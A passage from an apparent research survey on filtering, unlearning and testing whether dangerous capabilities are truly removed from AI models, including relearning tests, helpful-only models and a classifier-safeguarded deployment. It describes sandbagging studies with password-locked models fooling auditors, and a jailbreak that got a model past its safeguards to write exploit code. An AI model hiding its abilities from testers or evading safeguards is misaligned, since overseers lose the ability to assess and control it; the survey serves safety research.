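| The same, plus dialogues that refuse the most harmful material | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on that material | 20.0 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful patterns can't learn how to respond to them. Wu makes a similar case in *Filtering vs finetuning* with an analogy to raising an anti-racist child. Wu argues that parents should teach children about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter them from it.

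The table only partly supports this conclusion. Training on harmless text alone made the model somewhat easier to attack, but the larger changes came from adding new material. Much of that material was refusals and explanations of why something is wrong, so the models may have benefited more from practice at refusing than from a better understanding of harm.

Another of their experiments relies on recognition more directly. They inserted a marker into harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict it in such text. While the model writes, software can look one token ahead and discard the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. The most resistant model was the one pretrained on this marked harmful text. About 8 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, compared with about 30 per cent when they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning.

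*Deep Ignorance* reports further attacks on models from this study. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and attackers could also get past the filtered models' safeguards by putting examples of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt. Filtering can therefore weaken a model's ability to recognise toxic and otherwise harmful behaviour without reliably removing its ability to produce it.

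### Medicine

Rathi and Radford tested whether models trained on text with medical material filtered out could still recognise medical text. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations, using about two million labelled tokens. The probes on filtered models separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as the probe on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

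They also trained their largest models to refuse medical questions. The training examples paired common health searches with one-sentence refusals and everyday requests with normal answers. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

The model trained with token removal, in which a placeholder replaced every medical token, refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The two models refused everyday requests at about the same low rate. The model trained with the milder token filter, which could read medical tokens but never learned to predict them, refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. It did better when the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special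 token instead of a sentence, so its poor result may be partly due to how it was trained to refuse.

The token-filtered models could recognise medical questions that they could not answer. Before the refusal training, the model with the milder filter attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described both as a lack of heat. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to recognise a subject without being able to do anything useful in it.

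The token-filtered models' recognition was coarse, however. When Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers, the probes did much worse on these models than on the unfiltered one. Probes on the document-filtered model did better than those on the token-filtered models. The test used only their small models, with 61 million weights, so larger models might be able to make the distinction.

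Distinguishing neurology from infectious disease is closer to what safety requires than distinguishing medicine from everything else. A biology assistant should explain how vaccines work but refuse to explain how to make a virus spread more easily. Both questions belong to the same subject, so a model that recognises only the subject would have to refuse both.

### Understanding harm or noticing unfamiliar text

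*Deep Ignorance* offers a speculative hypothesis that could reconcile the results on toxicity and biology. A model may need to understand a disposition, such as being abusive, in order to resist it, but it may not need to have precise knowledge in order to avoid providing it. The part about knowledge is almost certainly true, because a model can't provide a fact that it doesn't have and can't work out. But a model that lacks knowledge can still write insults, because they take no expertise.

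The hypothesis explains why ignorance can be a good safeguard, but not how an ignorant model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford suggest that their models learned to distinguish the kinds of text they had trained on from the kinds they had not. Medical questions contain many words, such as "retinopathy", that the filter had removed. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so little of it would be unfamiliar to a model trained without it.

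This explanation fits several details of the results. Token removal hid medical words completely, and the resulting model refused medical questions most often. The milder filter let the model read the words, and that model refused about as often as the unfiltered one. A model that had learned only that certain text was unfamiliar would also struggle to separate two unfamiliar subjects, such as neurology and infectious disease.

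One possible reason for the document-filtered model's poor refusals is that it knew too little medicine to recognise the subject by its content, yet had seen too many medical words for them to stand out. Rathi and Radford found that about 77 per cent of documents contained some medical tokens, but their document filter removed only 18 per cent, so well over half of all documents stayed in the training data with medical words in them.

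Both explanations could be true, since one concerns which targets a model can safely be ignorant of and the other concerns how it recognises them. None of these studies ran the same tests on a disposition and a body of knowledge, so it is hard to say how much each explanation accounts for. To test for unfamiliarity, researchers could leave both medicine and maritime law out of a model's training and then train it to refuse only medical questions. If it also refused questions about maritime law, it would probably be reacting to unfamiliar text.

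### What the explanations predict for persuasion and hacking

Manipulative persuasion requires a disposition and general skill with language, but few precise facts. The hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* therefore predicts that a model trained without manipulative text could still manipulate people, and might be worse at recognising and resisting requests to do so. The unfamiliarity explanation also predicts poor recognition, because manipulation uses everyday words. So persuasion would be a poor test of which explanation is right.

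Hacking would be a better example. Under the disposition–knowledge hypothesis, developers could safely filter out precise facts, such as the details of a known flaw in a particular browser. But the model would need to understand what an attack is in order to resist helping attackers. The hypothesis is less informative about skill at reading code, which is neither a disposition nor a set of facts found in a few documents.

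If the unfamiliarity explanation is right, whether a filtered model refuses a request depends instead on the wording. A filtered model that had learned to refuse hacking requests would refuse those containing many specialist terms, such as "shellcode" (code that an attacker injects into a program). It would tend to miss an attack presented as routine debugging, because exploits use much the same functions and syntax as ordinary software. For the same reason, a monitoring probe on a model trained without attack data might catch openly malicious requests but miss disguised ones.

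A filtered model that failed to recognise a request about nerve agents would probably give a useless answer. Failing to recognise a hacking request is riskier, because a model with access to a computer can run its code, read the error messages and try again. This trial and error could make up for some of the knowledge that the filter removed.

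## How to show that a capability is gone

Developers who have filtered out, erased or suppressed a capability need evidence that it is gone. Suppose a model trained to unlearn biology scores 26 per cent on a test with four options per question, where guessing would average 25 per cent. The score could mean that the knowledge is gone. It could also mean that the knowledge remains but the model refuses to answer or needs a better prompt, or that the questions are so badly written that no model could pass.

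### What a low score can mean

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. Showing that a model doesn't possess a capability is hard, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found. Like the test in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the paper's definition of possessing a capability leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would bring back.

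A score of 26 per cent is imprecise even as a measure of what the model exhibits. If the test has 157 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 33 per cent. A score far below 25 per cent would be a bad sign, because a model has to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

Testing a reference model that certainly has biology knowledge can show whether the questions and the prompt work. Testing one that never learned biology shows what score to expect without that knowledge, which may be well above 25% if, as in WMDP, the longest option is correct unusually often.

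The test also needs someone who knows the subject to write the questions and, if the answers are open-ended, to mark them. A marker who knows no biology may mistake fluent nonsense for knowledge. The problem is worse when the model is more capable in the subject than anyone available to mark its answers.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test can show whether a model that fails a test still has the knowledge. Suppose the biology model scored 64 per cent before unlearning and 26 per cent after it. The developer fine-tunes it on some of the forgotten facts, then tests it on others, and it scores 58 per cent. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

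*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

By this formula, the model could at first answer 52 per cent of the questions without guessing, then about 1 per cent after unlearning and 44 per cent after the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning restored about 85 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy (33 of the original 39 percentage points), although it taught the model none of the held-out answers.

A model may be able to infer some facts from others, so the developer gives the same training to a reference model that never learned biology. If the reference model's score rises only from 25 to 28 per cent, nearly all of the treated model's recovery came from surviving knowledge. If it rises to 50 per cent, new learning could account for most of the recovery.

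Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design and began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost that fact, its weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those it would have had if the right answer were 1949. In symbols,

I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

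where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) is the list of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity reveals anything about the other. Since nobody can retrain a model in a world with a different answer, they used the score on held-out facts as a substitute.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four sets of questions. Three sets covered knowledge the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam subjects with little in common, and the topics in a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth covered the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 others for measuring recovery.

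They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. They used settings that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent.

For everything learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered to at least 88 per cent of the score that the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure compares raw scores, which include lucky guesses. If the original scored 64 per cent, a model that only guessed would reach 39 per cent of that score, and 88 per cent would mean that about 80 per cent of the above-chance ability had returned. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived. Retraining still recovered most of the event years even when the unlearning method RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25 per cent.

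The invented birth years were an exception. Recovery was still high for RMU, but below 35 per cent for the two other methods, which is little better than guessing if the original model knew nearly all of the birth years. A model that had never seen them reached only 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, which confirms that knowing some of them is little help in guessing the rest. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that unlearning can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model about invented authors and then have it forget them, may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

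They also tested their method on facts they knew were still in the weights. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn those years by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten years fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The method could still miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network.

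A bigger limitation is that the design works only for facts that don't reveal one another. Deeb and Roger say the design can't test whether a model has lost the ability to code, because practice on some programming problems helps with others. The same is true of finding software flaws. For such skills, the developer has to compare how quickly the treated model and a reference model learn.

### Recovery without the forgotten material

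Some models recover what they have unlearned without being trained on it again. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn a set of unusual aeroplane pictures. The classifiers then labelled about half of these pictures correctly. For several unlearning methods, further training on only the remaining data raised this to nearly all of them, but a model retrained from scratch without the pictures stayed at about half. The comparison needs unusual pictures because a model retrained without a set of typical aeroplane pictures still labelled nearly all of them correctly from the start.

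The methods that best resisted this recovery had moved the weights furthest from their original values. One of the most resistant methods, much like UNDO, added random noise to every weight and then repaired the model on the retain set. This also made the model somewhat less accurate on new pictures.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned language models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data. Someone who fine-tunes such a model for ordinary work could therefore restore the capability by accident.

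Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, recovered forgotten classes without any real pictures. They fed random lists of activations to an image classifier's last layer and recorded which class it chose and how confidently. They kept the labels of the most confident examples, relabelled the least confident ones as the forgotten class, and retrained only that layer on the result. Many unlearned models could then recognise real pictures of the forgotten class again. But the recovery was greater than in a model that had never seen the class for only some of the unlearning methods. General visual features can be enough to separate a new class from the others.

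### Looking inside the model

Relearning tests require extra training and a search for good settings, so researchers have tried to tell suppression from removal by examining a model's activations.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers from scratch without one class of pictures, to see how much such models differ by chance. They then scored how similar other models' activations on that class were to those of the ten, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model retrained without the class averaged 0.80, and the original model, which could recognize the class, averaged 0.58. A model treated with SCRUB, an unlearning method, got every picture of the class wrong but averaged only 0.52, so its activations were less like those of the ten than the original model's were.

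A low similarity may reflect damage to the model rather than surviving knowledge. This may explain why another method, UNSIR, averaged 0.02, since it had also reduced accuracy on the other classes to 28 per cent. Nor does a high similarity prove forgetting, and Yong and colleagues say only that a model within the range of the retrained ones shows no detectable sign of incomplete unlearning.

Restoration, published in February 2026, tests whether a treated model can still use the original model's features. *Suppression or Deletion* used a sparse autoencoder to divide an image classifier's activations into features, and picked out those that responded mainly to the forgotten class. For each picture, the researchers then changed the treated model's value *u* for such a feature to

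*u* + α (*o* − *u*),

where *o* is the original model's value and α is 10. If *u* is 0.5 and *o* is 2, the new value is 15.5, so the procedure goes far beyond copying the original. If the model now recognises the class, *Suppression or Deletion* concludes that unlearning had only suppressed it.

The paper tested 12 methods. One method, which trains the model on random labels, reduced accuracy on birds to zero, and restoration raised it to 100 per cent at each of the three layers tested. But restoration also raised accuracy to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent in the model retrained without birds from a pretrained checkpoint. Accuracy stayed at zero after restoration only for a method that resets some layers.

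The test needs the original model's activations on pictures of the forgotten class, so it depends on a model that has the capability. This also makes the results harder to interpret, because a high score shows that the treated model's later layers can still use the original's features, but not that the treated model could compute those features itself. A score of zero might mean that only the later layers can no longer use them. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

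Activation fragmentation doesn't need the original model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues give a language model a question about, say, Harry Potter, and then the same question with the identifying names replaced. They subtract one set of activations from the other, which removes much of what the wording contributes. The differences for many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

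To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into ten batches, average the differences within each batch and scale each average to length 1. The squared distance between two of these directions is

‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. It is zero if they match and 2 if they are at right angles. Across ten language models, the average distance was about 1.2 higher for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter, and every model showed a difference in the same direction. Part of this gap may come from the choice of subjects, since questions about a single fictional world have more in common than questions about unrelated authors.

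Scatter is a less useful measure after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to recover the knowledge. Greater scatter correlated with less recovery from examples placed in the prompt (−0.51). But related measures of dispersion correlated with more recovery from steering (0.48) and from automated searches for adversarial prompts (0.45). Correlations of this size leave about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. So developers can't treat scatter as a general sign that knowledge is gone, though it might help them decide which attacks to try first.

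Peleg and colleagues chose invented authors because they had no model that they could be certain had learned nothing about a real subject. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* avoids this problem in another way, by using two-layer networks small enough that researchers can inspect the weights directly to see what they encode. Nobody can yet do this with a large model.

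### Problems with retraining as the standard

Retraining a large model without the forget set is rarely affordable, and each new forget set would need its own retrained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* found that no family of methods it reviewed matched a retrained model, and that current benchmarks can't certify removal against attackers who try to recover the knowledge.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods using only gradients computed on the forget set can't match retraining in general. The simplest of these methods, gradient ascent, repeatedly changes the weights to increase the model's error on that data. Its result depends on the order in which the model learned its training data, and the method doesn't take that order into account.

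Their proof uses linear regression with more weights than training examples. Take two models that learned the same data in opposite orders and therefore have slightly different weights. With a squared error, the gradient is proportional to the error, so each step of gradient ascent increases the error by a fixed percentage. The difference between the models' predictions on a forgotten example grows at the same rate:

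difference after *t* steps = (1 + *m*)^*t* × initial difference,

where *m* depends on the step size and the example. If the initial difference is 0.01 and *m* is 0.1, the difference after 50 steps is about 1.17. No single retrained model's prediction can then be within 0.5 of both. Retraining each model in its own order would give two targets instead of one, but the distance between them would stay fixed while the unlearned models moved further apart.

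Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four datasets, changing only the point at which the copies learned a safety dataset. They then made the models unlearn the safety dataset. The effect of unlearning on mathematics test scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Models that had learned the safety data last usually forgot it most slowly.

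The result doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, such as RMU, or methods that prepare for unlearning during training. It also doesn't show that a capability must survive unlearning, since an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one and still be no better at biology.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A capable model might also do badly on a test because it has learned to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to sandbag to mislead auditors, or a model might do so to avoid restrictions. To study the problem, Greenblatt and colleagues trained *password-locked* models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The password restores the full ability, so researchers can be sure that the model still has it.

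They then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, though one example is far too little to teach a model to program. Recovering performance on multiple-choice exams took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem usually restored performance on others too.

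The good demonstrations of code and mathematics came from GPT-4, so eliciting the hidden ability relied on another capable model, and demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less of it. Reinforcement learning could often replace demonstrations if someone could tell right answers from wrong ones. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few right answers to reward. Elicitation may therefore be least reliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of everyone who could demonstrate the task.

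In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their capabilities. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. Another team had to identify those two, and could compare each model with a weaker reference model that the team knew to be harmless.

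The auditors first read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were confident that only one model was safe to release, and it was one of the two underperforming models. A probe had given useful evidence against that model, but the auditors didn't trust the result because probes also raised false alarms on harmless models.

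One of the harmless models was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors thought it was almost certainly sandbagging, because they expected more from a model of its size. They knew from the reference model what a weak model could do, but they couldn't tell what each of the other models should have been able to do.

In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training the model they had wrongly trusted on one correct demonstration of a test restored its hidden ability, and they now classified two of the five models correctly. They had no time to try this on the other underperforming model, but later analysis showed that the same technique would have exposed that model too. Training on demonstrations of other tasks would not have exposed it, because it underperformed only on one kind of security exercise.

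Restoring hidden ability was easier than detecting that a model had hidden it. One demonstration also raised a harmless model's score on a difficult science exam and the reference model's score on a reasoning test by 10 percentage points each. Training could also exaggerate how much a model had hidden. It raised one underperforming model's score on the security exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13.

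Under the game's rules, the harmless models could not score more than five points below the models they came from. Taylor and colleagues set this limit because they had no reliable way to tell whether a weakened model had lost an ability or learned to hide it.

The game involved only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it can't give reliable error rates. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities to serve their own goals, but a model that reasons openly about deceiving its testers might be easier to detect.

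### What testing can establish

Recovering a capability through training can prove that the model still had it, if the model regains more than a reference model could learn from the same training. Failing to recover it shows only that specific methods, applied with a specific amount of effort, did not raise performance above a specific level. *Deep Ignorance* reports this kind of result for its filtered models, including how much retraining they resisted.

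A developer who fails to recover a capability from a treated model can make that result more convincing by applying the same effort to two reference models. The first is a locked model known to have the capability, which shows whether the effort is enough to bring out a hidden ability. The second never learned the capability, and shows how quickly a model can learn it from scratch. If the effort unlocks the first model and the treated model learns no faster than the second, this is strong evidence that the capability was removed, at least against the methods tried. It isn't proof, because nobody can try every prompt, dataset and training method, and someone may later find an easier way to recover the capability.

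The second reference model may not exist for the skill of finding software flaws. In that case, the developer can report how many flaws the treated model found in a given set of programs, and how much training, computing time and access to tools it had. That would help in judging the risk of releasing the model, but it would not show how much of the original skill remained.

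## Where the capability remains

The most convincing tests of removal compare the treated model with one that still has the capability, so a developer who removes a dangerous capability from one model has a reason to keep it in another. If the treatment only suppressed the capability, the treated model still has it too, and the developer can't simply delete it there.

### What stays inside the treated model

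An ability is hard to delete when it depends on the same parts of a network as abilities the developer wants to keep. In the small networks that Samanta and colleagues built, silencing the output for feature B preserved feature A, which pointed in the opposite direction. But B could still be recovered, because the activations still encoded the difference B minus A.

Leaving out the networks' other features, the output for B is

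max(0, *q* (*x*_B − *x*_A) + *b*),

where *x*_A and *x*_B are the amounts of A and B in the input, *q* measures how strongly B raises its own output, and *b* is a constant called the bias. Suppose *q* is 1 and *b* is −0.1. An input with 0.8 of B and no A then gives an output of 0.7. If training lowers *b* to −1.2, the same input gives max(0, −0.4), which is zero. An input with 0.8 of A and no B gives max(0, −2), which is also zero. The outputs no longer distinguish the two inputs, but −0.4 and −2 still do. Putting *b* back to −0.1 restores the 0.7 for B and leaves A at zero.

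In the real networks, training also changed the weights that read the activations, but *q* stayed positive in all 100 networks with this geometry. With the old bias restored, inputs containing B therefore usually gave the higher output again. But when the threshold was set to allow about 1 per cent false alarms, the networks detected only 35.5 per cent of those inputs. One reason recovery was only partial is that different amounts of A and B can produce the same activations. For example, 0.3 of A alone produces the same activations as 0.6 of A with 0.3 of B.

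In another attempted repair, a larger output could be mistaken for a recovered ability. Samanta and colleagues replaced the output with the absolute value of the number inside the brackets. In the example, this gives 0.4 for B and 2 for A, so the output meant to indicate B is highest when only A is present. The same reversal occurred in all 100 networks. A test for recovery therefore needs inputs without the target as well as inputs with it.

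Restoring the bias recovered the capability only because the part of the network that computes the activations had stayed fixed. When the researchers trained that part too, at the same rate as the rest, B's contribution to the activations shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left the output at chance.

Most of this loss came from training the *other* outputs. Starting from suppressed networks, Samanta and colleagues trained only the 15 outputs they wanted to keep, and B's contribution fell to 0.0025. When they did the same but removed B from every input, the contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only B's own output reduced it to 0.1756. In these networks B has nothing to do with the other features, so its presence in the activations disturbs the network's estimates of them. In the simplest case, if B adds *v* times its own variation to the estimate of A, the average squared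 error grows by

*v*² σ²,

where σ² is the variance of B. Training reduces this error by shrinking *v*.

This might matter for unlearning, because developers usually keep the target out of the retain set. In the small networks, training without the target put no pressure on B's contribution. But B was unrelated to everything else, whereas dangerous virology is closely related to ordinary virology, and a model may need its knowledge of dangerous virology to predict ordinary virology text. Training on retained text could then preserve the target instead of removing it.

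Even after B's contribution had almost vanished, a non-linear classifier could still detect a trace of B in the activations. It ranked inputs with B above those without it 72 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent before suppression. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced this to chance.

Restoring the bias was also much less effective in some other networks. With an additional layer, inputs containing B gave the higher output 79 per cent of the time before suppression, but only 54 per cent after the bias was restored. In networks that had learned their own geometry, restoring the bias raised the figure from 54 to 66 per cent. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that large language models behave the same way. Their repair also requires a number saved from the network before suppression, so someone must have kept part of an earlier version.

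### What stays outside it

Developers usually have several other things that contain the capability or information about it:

| What remains | Why the developer has it | When the developer can delete it | What deletion costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The treatment starts from them | Once the treated model is ready, unless others have copies | New comparisons with the untreated model, and the chance to start again |
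| Teacher or frozen copy | It supplies targets during training | After training | The ability to repeat or extend the treatment |
| Helpful-only version | It shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and writes examples for classifiers | After testing | New tests of the same kind, and new examples |
| Forget set | It marks what the model should lose | After training and testing | Repeat relearning tests, and material for treating the next model |
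| Trained filter | It screens training data or conversations | A data filter after training, but a conversation filter only when the model is withdrawn | Screening for the next model, or protection for the current one |

The teacher is often a copy of the original weights, as in Erased Stable Diffusion, so deleting only one of the two leaves the capability in place. Safe Latent Diffusion and UnGuide use the capable model to generate every picture, so the developer can never delete it.

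The forget set and the filter can't carry out the target task, but they could help someone build a model that can. A forget set for biological weapons is a collection of the most relevant papers, already separated from harmless ones. A data filter can be run in reverse to assemble such a collection, much as Longpre and colleagues kept the most toxic web pages. Keeping the forget set can also defeat the purpose in privacy cases, such as when a company keeps someone's medical records to prove that its model has unlearned them.

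If a developer deletes a model and keeps only its test results, no one can later use better methods to elicit its hidden abilities. A good compromise might be to delete most copies and keep one on an isolated computer, though that copy would still need protection.

### Helpful-only models as measuring instruments

If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers can't tell from its answers how capable it is on the subject. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the released model on uncontroversial tasks. Such a model may not exist at any stage of ordinary training, because developers often teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. In that case, they have to build a less safe, helpful-only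 model specifically for testing.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several helpful-only and several safety-trained snapshots (copies saved during training), as well as the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic counted the scores from any snapshot when it assessed dangerous capabilities.

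Taking the best score from several snapshots tends to overstate what any one of them can do. If five snapshots are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. This error is reasonable to accept when underestimating a danger would be worse.

Testers can also underestimate a danger if a helpful-only model still refuses some requests. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta described some cyber tests of its Llama 3.1 models as "without guardrails", although the models kept refusing. They also object that Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of earlier Claude models without explaining how often those versions refused. As with the public model, it may be unclear whether a low score from such a model reflects refusals or a lack of capability.

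### What a pair of models reveals

Keeping the original model creates a further risk if outsiders can use both it and the treated version. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees, 40,000 dollars, and then removes one person's record at that person's request. The new average is 38,000 dollars. Anyone who saw both figures can work out the missing salary:

10 × 40,000 − 9 × 38,000 = 58,000.

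Neither average would have revealed it alone.

Privacy researchers have found a similar leak in machine unlearning. An attacker runs the same record through the model before and after a deletion and compares how confidently each version classifies it. A classifier trained on many pairs of these outputs can often tell whether the record was among the deleted data, even in some cases where the original model's output alone reveals little. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because a model retrained without the record also differs from the original in ways that depend on the record.

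The same comparison could reveal which capability a developer has removed. If an update changes a model's answers to only 200 of 100,000 technical questions, those 200 are a good guide to what the developer considers dangerous. This reveals little when the subject is as well known as nerve agents, but it would matter more if the developer had removed knowledge whose importance was not public, such as knowledge of an unpatched flaw in widely used software. An attacker with the original weights would already have the capability, but someone who could only question the two models might use the comparison to choose what to investigate.

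### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Sometimes a company keeps the capability in the model it sells. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, initially through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. Both have the same weights, so any difference in what users can do comes from the safeguards around them.

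Fable's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic also added classifiers for work that would speed up the development of leading AI models. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. In early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch. A false alarm therefore gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which makes it easier for Anthropic to set the classifiers cautiously. At launch, they sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

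Opus 4.8 wrote some working exploits for Firefox flaws when its safeguards were off. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* therefore overgeneralizes in saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Switching to Opus 4.8 replaces a very capable model with a weaker one that has its own safeguards.

When Anthropic ran cyber tests with Fable set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, Fable made no progress. These tests didn't include attempts to get around the classifiers. In a separate programme that rewarded outsiders for finding weaknesses, more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour). The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

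A company can lift one set of safeguards for vetted users and keep the others. Glasswing partners got the model without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Removing abilities from the weights would make this harder, because the company would need a separate model for each group or a way to switch off parts of a model, as in selective gradient masking.

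The later versions still use one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic used this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that it still applied in November. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), likewise describes more permissive safeguards as the only difference between Fable and Mythos.

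### When a filter needs repair

Three days after the June launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

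Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The bypass therefore hadn't exposed the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

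The episode shows why a developer may want to keep the materials used to build a filter. If Anthropic trains its newer classifiers as it did the earlier ones, on examples from a helpful-only model, deleting that model would slow such repairs. The repair also depended on Anthropic controlling the weights. If it had published them, a new classifier would not have affected the copies other people already had.

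### Reporting results from before and after safeguards

The weights and the safeguards can fail separately, so one set of test results can't describe both. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should test models before and after applying safeguards and report both sets of results. Tests without safeguards estimate what a thief, an insider or a successful jailbreaker could do, while tests with safeguards estimate what an ordinary attacker could do through the public service. Both kinds of test can underestimate the danger, because testers may fail to find the best prompts or attacks.

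They set out what each combination of results would mean:

| | Safeguarded model reliably refuses | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe to release, but later models need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe as a restricted service, but the weights need protection | Not ready for any release |

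A company needs to report both refusals and capabilities for readers to place its model in the table, because capabilities determine the row and refusals determine the column. The company can also use the two results together to decide where to spend money. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, for example, the company should concentrate on preventing theft of the weights.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that few included tests of models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had compared both versions of its o1 model. Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model, although customers could fine-tune it without restrictions on their data. Outside evaluators mostly tested safeguarded versions too, perhaps because companies gave them no access to the others.

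Anthropic's reports on Fable and Mythos now come closer to the proposal because they specify whether each test used Mythos 5 without safeguards or Fable 5 with them. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on cyber skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8. A reader who saw only Fable's results would think Anthropic had released a model with little new cyber ability. Anthropic has also promised US government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both.

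Detailed results might help attackers, for example by showing which weapons work a stolen model would be most useful for. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify withholding some results from the public. They propose mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies and, at a minimum, a public statement of whether the model crossed particular danger thresholds. That seems a sensible division, though the public would have to trust the officials who saw the details.

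To report both results, the company must also have an unprotected version at least until testing ends. A developer could test that version, publish the results and then delete it. This isn't possible for Fable, because its unprotected version is the same set of weights that customers use.

### Whether to keep the capability

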